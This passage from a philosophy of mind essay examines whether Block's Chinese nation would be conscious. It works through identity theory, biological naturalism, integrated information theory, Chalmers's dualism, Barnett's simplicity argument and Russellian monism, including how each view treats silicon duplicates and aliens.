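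In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), David Lewis imagined a madman and a Martian to separate the role of pain from its realiser. The madman has the same neural state that we have when we are in pain, but moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it, and it turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers. The Martian winces and complains as we do when pinched, but the pinch inflates small cavities in his feet instead of firing nerve fibres. Identifying pain with the role implies that only the Martian is in pain, while identifying it with the human realiser implies that only the madman is. Lewis wanted to say that both are, so he proposed that pain is whatever state plays the role in the creature's own kind. This covers the madman because his state plays the role in other people. Lewis remained a functionalist in the sense relevant to the Chinese nation, because the role determines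 which realisers count.

Some real patients have had something a little like mad pain. Block reports that people who have had a frontal lobotomy typically say that they still have pains but that the pains no longer bother them. They recognise a pinprick as sharp, yet have little or no desire to avoid it. Block took this to suggest that a pain has two components, a quale and a functional state, and that functionalists had described only the functional state. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because these patients still noticed and reported their pain, and so kept part of pain's functional role. A functionalist can say that by removing some of pain's effects, the surgery removed part of the pain.

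### Pain as a neural state

The identity theory is the oldest view that places experience in the realiser. U. T. Place, in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), and J. J. C. Smart, in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), argued that sensations are brain processes in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge. Scientists had to discover what lightning is, because nobody could have worked it out from the meaning of the word. The theory holds that pain is likewise some neural state, and that this too has to be discovered. Philosophers usually call this state C-fibre firing, after the thin nerve fibres that carry slow pain signals. The name is a placeholder, since those fibres lie mostly outside the brain and nobody thinks that their firing alone amounts to pain.

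Smart's main reason for identifying sensations with brain processes was simplicity. If sensations were something over and above brain processes, science would need extra laws to connect the two. Christopher Hill developed this argument in *Sensations* (1991). People feel pain whenever they are in a certain neural state, and we have to explain this correlation unless the pain and the state are the same thing. Nobody needs to explain why Mark Twain was always in the same room as Samuel Clemens, because they were the same man.

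David Papineau, in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), tries to explain why the identity of pain with a brain state still seems wrong. We can think about pain in scientific terms or by partly recreating the feeling. When we switch to scientific terms, the feeling is missing from our thought, and we conclude that it is missing from the brain state too. Critics suspect that an identity nobody can deduce is no different from the laws dualists use to link brain states to feelings.

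Hill's argument works better against dualists than against functionalists. In human beings, the neural state and the functional state occur together, so identifying pain with either would explain why pain always accompanies them. To justify choosing the neural state, the identity theorist needs a case in which one occurs without the other. The Chinese nation provides one, since it has the functional state but no citizen's radio call is a neural process of the right type, so the nation as a whole is not in pain.

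Not all early identity theorists saw things this way. Block counts Smart as a functionalist because Smart's analysis of sensation words left the physical nature of sensations open. For Smart, to say that you have an orange after-image is roughly to say that something is going on in you like what goes on when you really see an orange. The identity theory is now a minority position. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about a third accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness (cited in Meditations on Digital Minds, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*), and about 13 per cent chose the identity theory.

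### The octopus and the Martian

The standard objection to identity theory is that very different creatures can be in pain. Putnam pointed out in 1967 that the theory requires every creature in pain, whether a mammal, reptile, mollusc or alien, to be in the same physical-chemical state. He argued that the theory fails if a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry but the physical states behind their hunger differ. Block illustrates the same point with Coke machines, in which a lever in one model performs the same function as a voltage in another.

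Some identity theorists answer that pain is one physical state in humans and another in octopuses, just as temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but must be something else in a vacuum filled with radiation, which has no molecules. Block's objection to long either-or definitions applies here, because such a definition of pain does not tell us what humans and octopuses have in common that makes them all in pain. This is especially damaging for those who think that a state's physical nature determines how it feels, since it is hard to see why human pain and octopus pain should both hurt if their natures differ.

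William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that the objection is persuasive because it describes psychological states and brains at different levels of detail. We describe hunger so broadly that an octopus and a person share it, but we describe their brains so finely that nothing matches. Their hungers also differ when described in more detail, and their brains have a good deal in common when described more broadly. Neuroscientists routinely compare brain areas across species.

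Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro make a related point in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). They argue that a state has several realisers only if these do the same job in relevantly different ways. Shapiro's favourite example is the corkscrew. A corkscrew with a lever and one with a rack and pinion remove corks in different ways, but a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design do not, because the difference in metal has nothing to do with how they work. By this standard, many supposed cases of multiple realisation do not count as such.

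The standard also changes what an identity theorist should say about artificial brains. If an engineer replaced a neuron with a chip that did everything relevant in the same way, the chip would be another instance of the same kind of thing, like the aluminium corkscrew. The identity theorist would then avoid the charge of chauvinism. But if the "physical" kind includes anything that works in the same way, it is very close to a fine-grained functional kind, and the theory no longer clearly conflicts with functionalism.

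An identity theorist can also deny that the Martian is in pain. The octopus is a weak example for Putnam, since its neurons work by much the same electrical and chemical means as ours. The stronger examples are all imaginary, so the objection rests on our judgement that a Martian who behaved as we do would feel pain. Rejecting that judgement is fair, but the Chinese nation is imaginary too. An identity theorist who trusts intuition about the nation and dismisses it about the Martian needs a reason to treat the two cases differently.

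Papineau's view is more deflationary. He thinks our concept of pain is vague, so there may be no fact of the matter about whether a being with a silicon brain feels pain. In ordinary people, the functional role of pain and the physical state that realises it occur together, so the cases we have applied the word "pain" to do not settle which one we meant. Block calls the related problem of how we could know whether a being with a silicon brain is conscious the "harder problem of consciousness".

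### What living tissue might add

The identity theory leaves neuroscientists to identify the relevant brain state. Other materialists have been more specific and looked for the decisive property in biology.

The American philosopher John Searle was the best known of them. His *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) contains the Chinese Room argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. One reply was that a program could copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered by having the man operate a system of water pipes, with a valve for each synapse, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. If citizens replaced the valves and radios replaced the pipes, the case would be very close to the neuron-by-neuron nation, although Searle was writing about understanding.

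According to Searle, the pipes lack the brain's causal powers. He thought that brains produce consciousness as stomachs produce digestion, and that simulating either process on a computer doesn't produce it. Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) describes Searle's view as the claim that conscious states are higher-level, irreducible properties of neurobiological states. Searle never said which causal powers matter. He thought scientists would have to find out, just as they would have to find out whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. His evidence consists of his thought experiments and the claim that brains cause consciousness, which no materialist disputes. This evidence gives a reason to look for a special causal power but doesn't help identify one.

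The Australian philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith is more definite and proposes two candidates, metabolism and large-scale electrical activity. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, he tries to close the gap between matter and experience in steps. He argues that physical processes explain living activity, living activity explains simple forms of cognition, and cognition in a creature with a metabolism explains experience. In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, he draws on research into animals from bees to jellyfish and gives the main role to electrical oscillations that move rhythmically across cell membranes. He thinks artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce them.

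Neurons influence one another by sending signals to particular targets, and a network of radios could copy that. They also take part in rhythms that extend over large regions of the brain, which a list of the connections between neurons leaves out. These rhythms change when people fall into a dreamless sleep or go under an anaesthetic, which is evidence that they matter for consciousness. But the pattern of signals between neurons changes at the same time, so a functionalist can explain the same facts. In a talk at New York University, Godfrey-Smith (2023) acknowledged that the argument that surgeons could replace a brain cell by cell without changing the person's experience has great intuitive force. He replied that substitutes made of other materials would not really behave as neurons do. He does not rule out artificial consciousness, but thinks it would need very different hardware.

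Seth, a British neuroscientist, offers the most detailed proposal. He calls his view biological naturalism and defines it as the claim that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He starts from predictive processing, a theory of perception on which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guess when the signals differ from what it predicted. We consciously perceive the content of the best guess. Visual guesses serve to find out what is there, whereas guesses about the inside of the body serve mainly to keep things such as blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks this difference explains why emotions feel good or bad while visual experiences present objects in space.

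The connection to life extends from the body as a whole to its individual cells. A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts and maintains its boundary, a property that biologists call autopoiesis. Neither a car factory nor a computer produces itself in this way. Seth argues that a self-producing system has no sharp line between what it does and what it is. He uses work by the British neuroscientist Karl Friston to link this to perception. In this work, surprise measures how improbable an organism's sensory signals are on its own model of the world. Friston's variational free energy, which the organism can in principle estimate, is never smaller than this surprise. An organism that keeps its free energy low stays within the narrow range of states in which it can survive. Seth suggests that cells using energy to maintain themselves and brains reducing prediction errors may be doing physically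 the same thing, though he acknowledges that researchers still dispute this.

His other evidence concerns how hard it is to separate a neuron's signalling from its chemistry:

- Nitric oxide, which many neurons use as a signal, spreads freely through cell membranes. The philosopher Rosa Cao points out that an artificial copy would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places.
- Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels proposed in 2023 that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so that a spike can be both a message and a piece of housekeeping.
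- The biochemist Nick Lane has proposed that anaesthetics work by disrupting processes in mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, and that the electrical fields these processes generate contribute to conscious states.

Lane's proposal bears directly on consciousness but is still a hypothesis. The other two show that neurons would be very hard to copy, but not that a successful copy would feel nothing, because a functionalist can add the housekeeping and the spread of nitric oxide to the list of roles. The entanglement also occurs in non-living things. Seth recounts that in the 1990s the engineer Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to design circuits on reconfigurable chips. Some of the circuits relied on where their components lay in relation to the chip's power supply. Others worked only at a certain room temperature, so Thompson put chips in refrigerators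 at different temperatures.

Seth's biological naturalism comes in a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, consciousness depends on functions, such as continuous electrical processes or precise timing, that perhaps only living things can carry out. In the strong form, it depends on the material itself, or on functions such as metabolism that involve particular materials by definition. Only the strong form conflicts with functionalism as a claim about what experience is. On the weak form, a perfect functional duplicate would be conscious, and the disagreement is over whether anyone could build one. Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, also distinguishes two versions of biological naturalism and finds neither entirely compelling. According to one, computers cannot achieve some broad kind of functional or behavioural sophistication that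 consciousness requires. This version gives no reason to deny experience to the Chinese nation, because Block stipulates that the nation has a person's entire functional organisation.

A keynote speaker at the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP) rejected the choice between role and realiser, arguing that the two are inseparable in living, conscious beings. Piccinini, on The Brains Blog, similarly regards conscious states as partly functional and partly qualitative aspects of their realisers. If they are right, Block's nation may be impossible under our laws of nature, though his argument requires only that it be metaphysically possible.

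### Block's meat hypothesis

Block takes seriously the possibility that consciousness requires the biological mechanisms behind the brain's computations. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* he calls this the meat hypothesis and says that most current theories of consciousness assume, without argument, that it is false.

Block's main candidate is electrochemical processing. In our nervous systems, an electrical pulse travels along a neuron and usually causes it to release a chemical, which crosses a tiny gap and affects the next neuron. Comb jellies, probably the earliest branch of the animal family tree, have a largely electrical nervous system, with chemical synapses only where it meets the senses. Sponges have no nervous system. Every animal that anyone seriously considers conscious, from insects to mammals, belongs to a lineage that evolved electrochemical processing. He takes this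 to suggest that chemistry provides something electricity alone does not.

The obvious alternative explanation is that chemical synapses are better for computation. *Does consciousness require biology?* reports that Block discusses both learning, which requires chemical synapses in organic brains, and inhibition, in which one neuron quietens another, though he admits that electrical synapses can also inhibit. An evolutionary comparison cannot separate the two explanations if the animals with chemical synapses also behave more flexibly. The comparison also covers very few lineages, which differ in many other ways.

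Block also concedes that the particular ions involved, such as sodium and potassium, are probably not essential. In response, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau in effect asked where the mechanism is. *Does consciousness require biology?* develops this into a dilemma. If the special property of chemical synapses affects what we do and say, it must do so through the firing of neurons, and something else could have the same effect on that firing. If it has no such effect, it is hard to see how a scientist could ever test whether it matters. Block has a partial answer. Every role has a realiser, which may play a smaller role of its own, but he thinks that if we keep going down we eventually reach something that is not computation. He accepts that no one yet knows why biology would be crucial and says that finding out would take a breakthrough.

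The Chinese nation is a difficult case for all these views. Every message in Block's nation passes through a living human brain, and the nation contains far more chemical synapses, membrane oscillations and metabolism than any one person. A materialist who says that the nation feels nothing because it lacks these things is mistaken, and would have to argue instead that they are in the wrong place.

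Godfrey-Smith can naturally say that each citizen's brain has its rhythms but no rhythm extends across the citizens, because radio messages do not join their membranes together. Seth can say that the signals between citizens predict the condition of an artificial body that has nothing to keep alive. His case is a little less clear, since a country, unlike a computer, feeds itself, replaces its members and defends its borders, but the radio traffic plays no part in this. Block could say that the chemistry occurs inside the messengers, while the nation's own states consist of the messages. He wrote in 1978 that what seems important is how the minds of the parts contribute to the functioning of the whole. That is plausible, but it concerns how the ingredients work together, and an appeal to ingredients alone does not exclude the nation.

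### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory explicitly addresses the relation between parts and wholes. The Italian neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2004 and has revised it several times since. According to the theory, a system's experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects among its physical parts. In this theory, the amount of consciousness is a number, Φ (phi), which measures how much the system as a whole constrains its own past and future beyond what its parts do separately.

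A system of two units, each either on or off, illustrates the idea. If each unit copies the other's last state at every step, replacing the signal in either direction with coin tosses makes the receiving unit unpredictable. The whole does something that the separated parts do not, so Φ is above zero. If each unit copies only its own last state, separating them changes nothing and Φ is zero. Φ is also zero if A affects B but B never affects A, because cutting the connection from B to A changes nothing. In larger systems, Φ depends on the cut that makes the least difference.

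Tononi and Christof Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, use integrated information theory to explain why the cerebellum, which holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, seems to contribute little or nothing to consciousness. People can lose much of it and remain conscious. According to the theory, this is because the cerebellum consists of many modules that hardly affect one another, so a cut between them does little damage. Marcello Massimini, Tononi and colleagues found in 2005 that a magnetic pulse to the cortex set off activity that spread widely in people who were awake but stayed local in deep sleep. These findings fit the theory, but they also fit theories such as Dennett's, which ties consciousness to widespread availability of information.

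Integrated information theory is about causes and effects, but it is not a form of functionalism. Φ depends on the physical units and how they actually affect one another, whereas many physical systems can run the same program. Graham Findlay and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with a small circuit and a simple computer that simulated it perfectly. The two were functionally equivalent, but the computer's causal structure was different and split into small fragments. Seth describes the theory as one on which cause-effect structure matters and functional organisation does not. It implies that a digital simulation of your brain would have almost no experience, however well it behaved, but that a physical network whose units affected one another just as your neurons do could have the same experience as you.

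The theory implies that some unintelligent systems are conscious. Scott Aaronson, an American computer scientist, pointed out in 2014 that a large enough arrangement of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a system would be conscious, even if it were a plain two-dimensional grid. People who reject functionalism because they cannot believe that a nation is conscious may not find a conscious grid much easier to accept.

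### Exclusion and the conscious citizens

The theory's implications for the nation depend on a rule called exclusion. Systems can overlap, as when your brain contains its left half and is also part of the larger system that you and a friend form when you talk. Each may have some integrated information, but under this rule only the one with the highest Φ among any set of overlapping systems is conscious. The rule also picks out a single level of detail and a single time scale. Tononi and Koch conclude that a group of people has no experience of its own, because the links between people integrate far less than the links within each brain.

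The reason for the rule is that experience is definite. You have this experience, and do not also have a fainter one that leaves out the left half of your visual field or a larger one that includes your friend's. An opponent can agree and still doubt that the rule follows, because several overlapping systems might each have a definite experience without noticing the others.

In Block's original nation, citizens influence one another only through a letter on the satellites and the activity of the artificial body. These links integrate a billion people only weakly, so each citizen's Φ would presumably be much higher than the nation's, and the nation would feel nothing. The same probably holds if 1.4 billion citizens each do the work of about 61 neurons. Each citizen would then work through 61 sets of calls from a list, much like a computer running a simulation, and the physical units would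 no longer correspond to individual neurons.

Now suppose that there are 86 billion people, one for each neuron of the person they copy. If they never make mistakes and respond only to the radio, then the network of citizens, with each citizen treated as a single unit, has the same pattern of causes and effects as the copied brain. Its Φ should therefore be the same. But each citizen's own brain has a Φ of about that size too. So the nation's Φ is about equal to that of each member, whereas the Φ of a group of friends is far lower than that of each friend.

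The result then depends on whose brain is copied. Any citizen with a higher Φ than the nation would exclude every system that included them. The network could lose a handful of citizens with little effect, as a brain can lose a handful of neurons, but losing half of them would wreck it. So the copied brain would have to be more integrated than nearly all of the 86 billion brains that copy it. In practice the nation would almost certainly fall short, since real citizens are unreliable and easily distracted, which lowers its Φ further. This assumes that the theory's rules allow a whole person to count as one unit, and Tononi's group has revised those rules more than once.

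If the nation did win, its citizens would lose their experiences but go on passing messages and complaining of boredom. If a few people then left and the nation's Φ fell below that of its remaining citizens, those citizens would become conscious again, with no change in anyone's behaviour. This case illustrates Schwitzgebel's 2014 objection to Tononi that exclusion makes consciousness nearly irrelevant to what people do.

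Exclusion resembles Putnam's clause, which barred minds from having other minds as parts, but it is less arbitrary because it compares systems by Φ, a quantity the theory already uses. It still conflicts with Block's judgement about the particle people. If tiny pilots with brains like ours flew all the particles in your head, each pilot might well have a Φ as high as yours, and you could lose your experience although your neurons worked exactly as before. The rule also conflicts with Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, since two systems could match neuron for neuron and one could lack experience only because its units had minds of their own.

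Even supporters of the theory disagree about whether it is a form of materialism. A materialist can accept it as an identity theory in which experience is identical to a causal structure rather than a type of neural state. Tononi and several of his colleagues instead describe it as a kind of idealism. They hold that only experience exists in its own right, and they use "physical" to mean only having causes and effects that an observer can manipulate and measure.

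### The nation, a silicon duplicate and an alien

These views agree much more about the radio nation than about two other cases, the silicon duplicate and the alien. The silicon duplicate has a human body, but a chip replaces each neuron and sends the signals that the neuron would have sent. The alien evolved on another planet, is alive and behaves much as we do, but it has a different chemistry and nothing a biologist would call a neuron.

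| View | Radio nation | Silicon duplicate | Alien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theory, with human neural states | Feels nothing | Feels nothing | Feels nothing |
| Identity theory, with broader physical kinds | Feels nothing, if radio calls differ relevantly from synapses | Feels, if the chips work in the same relevant way | Feels, if its cells do |
| Searle | Feels nothing | Feels nothing, unless silicon has the brain's causal powers | Feels, if its chemistry has those powers |
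| Godfrey-Smith | Feels nothing | Probably feels nothing on familiar hardware | Could feel, if it has a metabolism and similar electrical patterns |
| Seth | Feels nothing, since its signals do not serve to keep it alive | Probably feels nothing, unless it is also in some sense alive | Could feel |
| Block | Probably feels nothing | Doubtful | Could feel |
| Integrated information theory | Feels nothing, unless its Φ exceeds that of its citizens | Feels, if the chips are physically connected as neurons are; almost nothing if one computer simulates them all | Feels, to the degree that its Φ is high |

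Most of the entries for Godfrey-Smith, Seth and Block are applications of their general views to cases they do not discuss in this form. The alien is the easiest case for the biological views. Seth explicitly rejects carbon chauvinism, the idea that only carbon-based life can be conscious. Sean Carroll, a physicist who interviewed Block for his podcast in January 2026, says Block would accept a different chemistry that played the same physiological role.

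In 1978, Block gave a reason for treating the alien and the silicon duplicate differently. He argued that if the only reason to think that something has a mind is that someone built it to be functionally equivalent to us, then differences in its neurophysiology or information processing are reasons for doubt. This principle applies to the nation and the silicon duplicate, since their makers designed them to behave as we do. Nobody designed the alien to imitate us, so its complaints of pain need some other explanation, and a good one is that it is in pain. However, the principle concerns evidence, and it would not cast doubt on a silicon duplicate that had evolved by itself on another planet, even if it had exactly the same chips in its head.

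## Dualism: what it does and does not say about the nation

Materialists disagree about whether experience depends on organisation, neurons or Φ, but they agree that the physical facts determine which systems have it. Property dualists deny this. Their main argument uses an imaginary creature that resembles a human much more closely than the Chinese nation does.

### The zombie argument

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers describes his zombie twin, a creature identical to him molecule for molecule. Chalmers looks out of the window, enjoys the green of the trees and the taste of a chocolate bar, and feels a dull ache in his right shoulder. The twin looks out of an identical window, chews an identical chocolate bar and complains about his shoulder, because the same physical processes are going on in him, but there is nothing it is like to be him. Unlike the zombies in films, a philosophical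 zombie behaves exactly as its conscious counterpart does.

Chalmers thinks that our laws of nature probably rule zombies out. His argument needs only the claim that they could have existed under other laws. Chalmers states it most carefully in his 2002 paper, where P stands for all the microphysical truths about the universe and Q for any truth about experience, such as that someone has a headache:

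1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If it is metaphysically possible, materialism is false.
4. Therefore, materialism is false.

The argument works equally well with a physical duplicate of our world where people have experiences but you see blue where you now see red. The third premise follows from the definition of materialism, so the dispute is about the first two.

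In the first premise, "conceivable" means that even a perfect reasoner could not rule the situation out by thought alone. Being able to picture the situation is not enough, because people can seem to conceive of things that are impossible. For example, someone might claim to imagine that Fermat's last theorem is false by imagining that mathematicians have announced a counterexample. But the theorem is true, so they have only imagined mathematicians making a mistake. A materialist who rejects the first premise has to find a similar mistake in the description of the zombie. Chalmers compares zombies to a mile-high unicycle. Describing such a unicycle is about all anyone can do to show that it is possible, but anyone who calls it impossible should be able to point to the contradiction.

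Chalmers also uses the Chinese nation to support this premise, although he suspects that the nation would be conscious. Most people can make sense of the idea that the nation reproduces a person's functional organisation and feels nothing. Chalmers argues that this description would still make sense if neurons replaced the citizens one by one, because the idea of a neuron does not imply experience. The description would then be of a brain that feels nothing. Chalmers needs people only to understand the doubt that the nation feels, while Block needed them to share it.

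One objection is that vitalists made much the same argument about life. They thought that living things needed something beyond physical mechanisms, and they were wrong. Chalmers answers that vitalists mainly doubted whether mechanisms could do what living things do, such as reproduce and adapt, and that their doubts faded as biochemists explained how. If neuroscientists explained everything a brain does, we could still ask why doing it feels like anything.

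The second premise faces a well-known counterexample: it seems conceivable that water is not H₂O, but it is not possible, since water is H₂O. Dualists, following Kripke, reply that we misdescribe what we imagine in this case. We imagine a world whose lakes contain some other clear, drinkable liquid, and that world is possible, but the liquid in it is not water. We cannot explain away the zombie world like this, because anything that feels like pain is pain, so a world where nothing feels like pain contains no pain. We may still have misdescribed the physical side of the zombie world, and Russellian monists, who locate experience in the inner nature of matter, use this possibility to resist the argument.

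In *Undefeated dualism*, Bogardus (2012) argues that appearances also support dualism. Even materialists such as Papineau and Dennett admit that conscious feelings seem to be something other than events in the brain, and Bogardus thinks we should believe that things are as they seem unless we find a good reason not to. Some materialists reply that we wrongly take pain and brain states to be different things because pure thought cannot connect our concepts of them. Bogardus answers that someone who knows only that "Chomolungma" is the name of something has no idea that it is Mount Everest, but doesn't have the impression that it is something else. Pain does seem to be something other than brain activity, so a missing link between concepts cannot be the whole explanation. This is a good reply to that explanation, though materialists have others.

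The philosopher Frank Jackson's knowledge argument has the same conclusion. In it, Mary is a neuroscientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she seems to learn something new.

### Laws that link brains to experience

If the physical facts do not settle which experiences there are, something else must explain why experience varies so regularly with what happens in the brain. Chalmers explains this regularity by psychophysical laws.

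These laws would be basic, like the most basic laws of physics. Physicists explain the motion of the planets by mass and gravity, and they may explain gravity by something deeper, but eventually they reach properties and laws that they have to accept without explanation. Chalmers thinks that experience, or some unknown property that gives rise to it, is a basic property like charge and space-time. He points out that physicists have accepted new basic properties before. When they failed to explain electricity and magnetism mechanically in the nineteenth century, they accepted electric charge as basic, and James Clerk Maxwell introduced new laws to govern it. The physicist Steven Weinberg hoped for a final theory from which everything else would follow, but even he conceded that it might explain only the "objective correlates" of consciousness.

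Chalmers calls his view naturalistic dualism. Unlike Descartes, he does not believe in a soul that moves the body. He accepts that physical events have physical causes, and his laws attach experiences to physical processes without changing them. He suspects that many people who call themselves materialists already believe something like this. They say that the mind "arises from" the brain, but nobody says this of learning, because learning is simply something the brain does.

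The comparison with Maxwell is helpful but limited. Physicists could test Maxwell's laws with instruments because charged objects move differently from uncharged ones. Chalmers's laws make no difference to how anything moves, which makes them hard to discover and leads to objections about whether experience can cause anything.

### One nation, two kinds of dualist

If the zombie argument works, it shows that there are psychophysical laws. It would show this whatever the laws were, so it does not show which systems they apply to. Dualism alone therefore does not settle whether the Chinese nation would be conscious.

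Chalmers thinks the laws obey his principle of organisational invariance, and that the relevant organisation is whatever determines everything a system is disposed to do. He calls this position nonreductive functionalism. It is functionalist because organisation determines which systems have experiences, and nonreductive because the experiences are over and above the organisation. On this view, if the citizens reproduced your brain's organisation in enough detail while you had a headache, the nation would have a headache too. Dennett's view has the same consequence, but for him the headache would consist in what the citizens were doing.

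Another dualist might think that the laws link consciousness to neurons, or to some process that occurs only in neurons. The nation as a whole would then feel nothing, however well the citizens did their jobs. Searle comes close to this view, although he always denied being a dualist. He allowed that a physical duplicate of a person could logically lack consciousness, and he compared the way brains cause consciousness to the way H₂O molecules cause liquidity. Chalmers objects that the comparison fails because we cannot coherently describe a molecule-for-molecule copy of liquid water that is not liquid. If a copy of a brain could lack consciousness, consciousness is an extra ingredient in a way that liquidity is not, and Chalmers counts this as property dualism.

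Psychophysical laws could take many other forms. A dualist could borrow Φ from integrated information theory and propose a law that experience increases with Φ. They could also turn Putnam's clause against minds made of minds into a law. A basic law needs no further explanation, so a dualist can adopt the clause without contradiction, but others would want a reason to believe that such a law exists.

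### What could decide between the laws

Our evidence does not favour either kind of law, because everyone whose experience we are sure of has both neurons and the organisation of a human brain. Chalmers imagines an "experience meter" that could detect whether a system was conscious. He points out that it would give us only correlations and would not explain why there was experience at all, but a correlation is enough for the dualist's purpose here. If we could point the meter at the nation, we could choose between the laws. Without one, we have only the nation's reports, which would be the same under either law.

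One alternative is to look for the simpler law. Chalmers expects the basic psychophysical laws to be simple and elegant, as basic laws of physics usually are. This seems to count against laws about neurons, which are complicated cells of many kinds. A basic law that mentioned them would be a little like a law of gravity that mentioned apples. But "organisation in enough detail to fix a system's dispositions" is not simple either. Chalmers recognises this and treats his principle as a consequence of deeper laws, which he speculates may concern information. The neuron dualist can likewise say that the deeper law concerns some electrical or chemical process that happens to occur in neurons. Until someone states the deeper laws, it is hard to say which are simpler.

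Chalmers does not trust the impression that the nation would feel nothing. He notes that it seems just as strange for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, yet they do. This is consistent with his argument for dualism, which relies on what seems conceivable, because that argument concerns what could have been the case, whereas whether the nation has experience depends on the actual laws.

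Someone who rejects functionalism because the nation seems mindless gets little help from Chalmers's case for dualism. If they become a dualist, they still need a reason to think that the psychophysical laws tie experience to neurons rather than to functional organisation. Chalmers argues for organisation by imagining that silicon chips replace a person's neurons one at a time. A dualist who ties experience to neurons has to say what would happen to that person's experience during the replacement.

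### Subjects without parts

The philosopher David Barnett offers a different explanation of why the nation seems mindless. *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind* (2008) begins with two people instead of a billion. There was something it was like to be Descartes and something it was like to be Hobbes, but surely nothing it was like to be the pair. If two people pinch their arms, each feels a pain, but the pair does not feel a third.

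Barnett then asks what is wrong with the pair and tests the obvious answers by changing the example:

- **It has too few parts.** Adding more people makes no difference. It seems absurd that everyone on earth could be in agony while the world's population, as a further subject, was in bliss.
- **Its parts are of the wrong kind.** A pair of carrots or a pair of neurons seems no better.
- **Its parts are not related in the right way.** Imagine shrinking Descartes and Hobbes, putting them in the mathematician Fermat's skull and training them to do the jobs of his two hemispheres. When someone pinches Fermat's arm, his mouth says "Stop that!", but it still seems absurd that the pair inside feels the pinch.
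- **It is a mere collection and not an organised structure.** Suppose that Descartes and Hobbes form themselves into a human throne for Queen Christina. The throne is a structure, but it seems no more likely to feel anything.

Perhaps a subject needs all of these things together. In *You are Simple*, Barnett tests this by moving in stages from the pair of people to a human body. One stage is Block's nation, which has a billion parts in the right relations. In another, scientists separate the neurons of your brain, keep each in its own container miles from the others, and connect them by radio. On Mondays the neurons rest and human understudies operate their radios. Barnett thinks it is absurd that the understudies could together be a subject on Monday, and just as absurd that the scattered neurons could be one on Tuesday. In the last stage he imagines looking at an intact body through magical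 goggles that show its individual particles and the great stretches of empty space between them. This cloud of particles seems no more likely to taste French fries than a galaxy does.

Barnett concludes that our ordinary idea of a conscious subject requires it to be simple, meaning that it has no parts. We usually overlook this with human bodies because they look like solid, single things, and because we think of a person as having a body rather than being one. We can imagine waking up in Paul McCartney's body, but we can't make sense of a desk and a chair swapping bodies. The 2008 paper makes a claim only about this idea, but in *You are Simple*, Barnett argues that the idea is correct and that none of us has parts.

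This argument rules out conscious brains as well as conscious nations. Barnett accepts this consequence, but most people will think that the argument proves too much. We have much evidence that experience depends on the brain, and the simplest explanation might be that we are our brains. Barnett answers that if we opened our heads and found little men whose activities matched our experiences, we still could not believe that we were groups of little men, and he sees no relevant difference between little men and neurons. A materialist can reply that we would eventually have to believe it, however strange it seemed.

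Block wants to keep the judgement that the nation lacks qualia but drop the same judgement about brains, because we know brains can have qualia. Barnett argues that this is inconsistent if both judgements come from the same source, just as you can't trust a thermometer in the bedroom after it gives the wrong temperature in the kitchen. So if the nation seems mindless only because it has parts, as brains do, a materialist who believes that brains have experiences should give that impression no weight.

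This is a serious challenge to Block, but it depends on Barnett being right about where the judgement comes from. Block judges that a person made of his tiny particle pilots would still feel pain, although that person has even more obvious parts than the nation does. Barnett replies that Block assumes from the start that people have parts, and that without this assumption the swarm of tiny spaceships would seem as mindless as the nation. Readers who share Block's reaction have some reason to think that the judgement depends on more than simplicity. The goggles are also a questionable test, because nobody looking through them could see that McCartney was digesting his lunch, even if he were.

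Other explanations would rule out the pair without ruling out brains. Perhaps no conscious being can be part of another, a principle close to exclusion in integrated information theory. Pairs of people and nations would then not be conscious, because their members are. The pair of carrots would need a different explanation, such as its lack of suitable organisation, but nothing requires a single explanation for both cases. Rory Madden suggests that we expect a subject to be all in one piece, but a brain seen through Barnett's goggles is not in one piece, and Mills (2020), in *Consciousness and Topology*, argues that the suggestion fails to explain the judgement about pairs.

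If subjects have to be simple, the natural next step is substance dualism, the view that the subject is a non-physical thing distinct from the body. Barnett points out that this does not strictly follow, because a subject might be a single electron in the body, though he admits that this is unlikely. The simple-subject view poses a bigger problem for property dualism, because Chalmers's laws give experiences to systems with many parts, such as brains. If we cannot understand how such a system could have an experience, a law that assigns it one will not help us.

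Even substance dualism does not settle the case of the nation. According to a substance dualist, you feel your headache, not your brain, and laws connect you to your brain. Laws might connect the citizens' activity to a simple subject in the same way. Barnett sees no absurdity in the idea that a person could survive while little men gradually replaced their neurons. So the nation could feel nothing, strictly speaking, while a subject that depended on it had a terrible headache. Whether such a subject exists depends on whether the laws are about organisation or neurons, the same question that divides property dualists.

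### Experience in the inner nature of matter

Russellian monists, named after Bertrand Russell, try to avoid both dualism and the zombie argument. Physics describes what matter does, such as how electrically charged objects attract and repel one another, but not what charge is in itself. Russellian monists suggest that the underlying property is connected with experience. Panpsychists think it is a simple kind of experience, while panprotopsychists think it is something more basic that yields experience when matter comes together in the right way.

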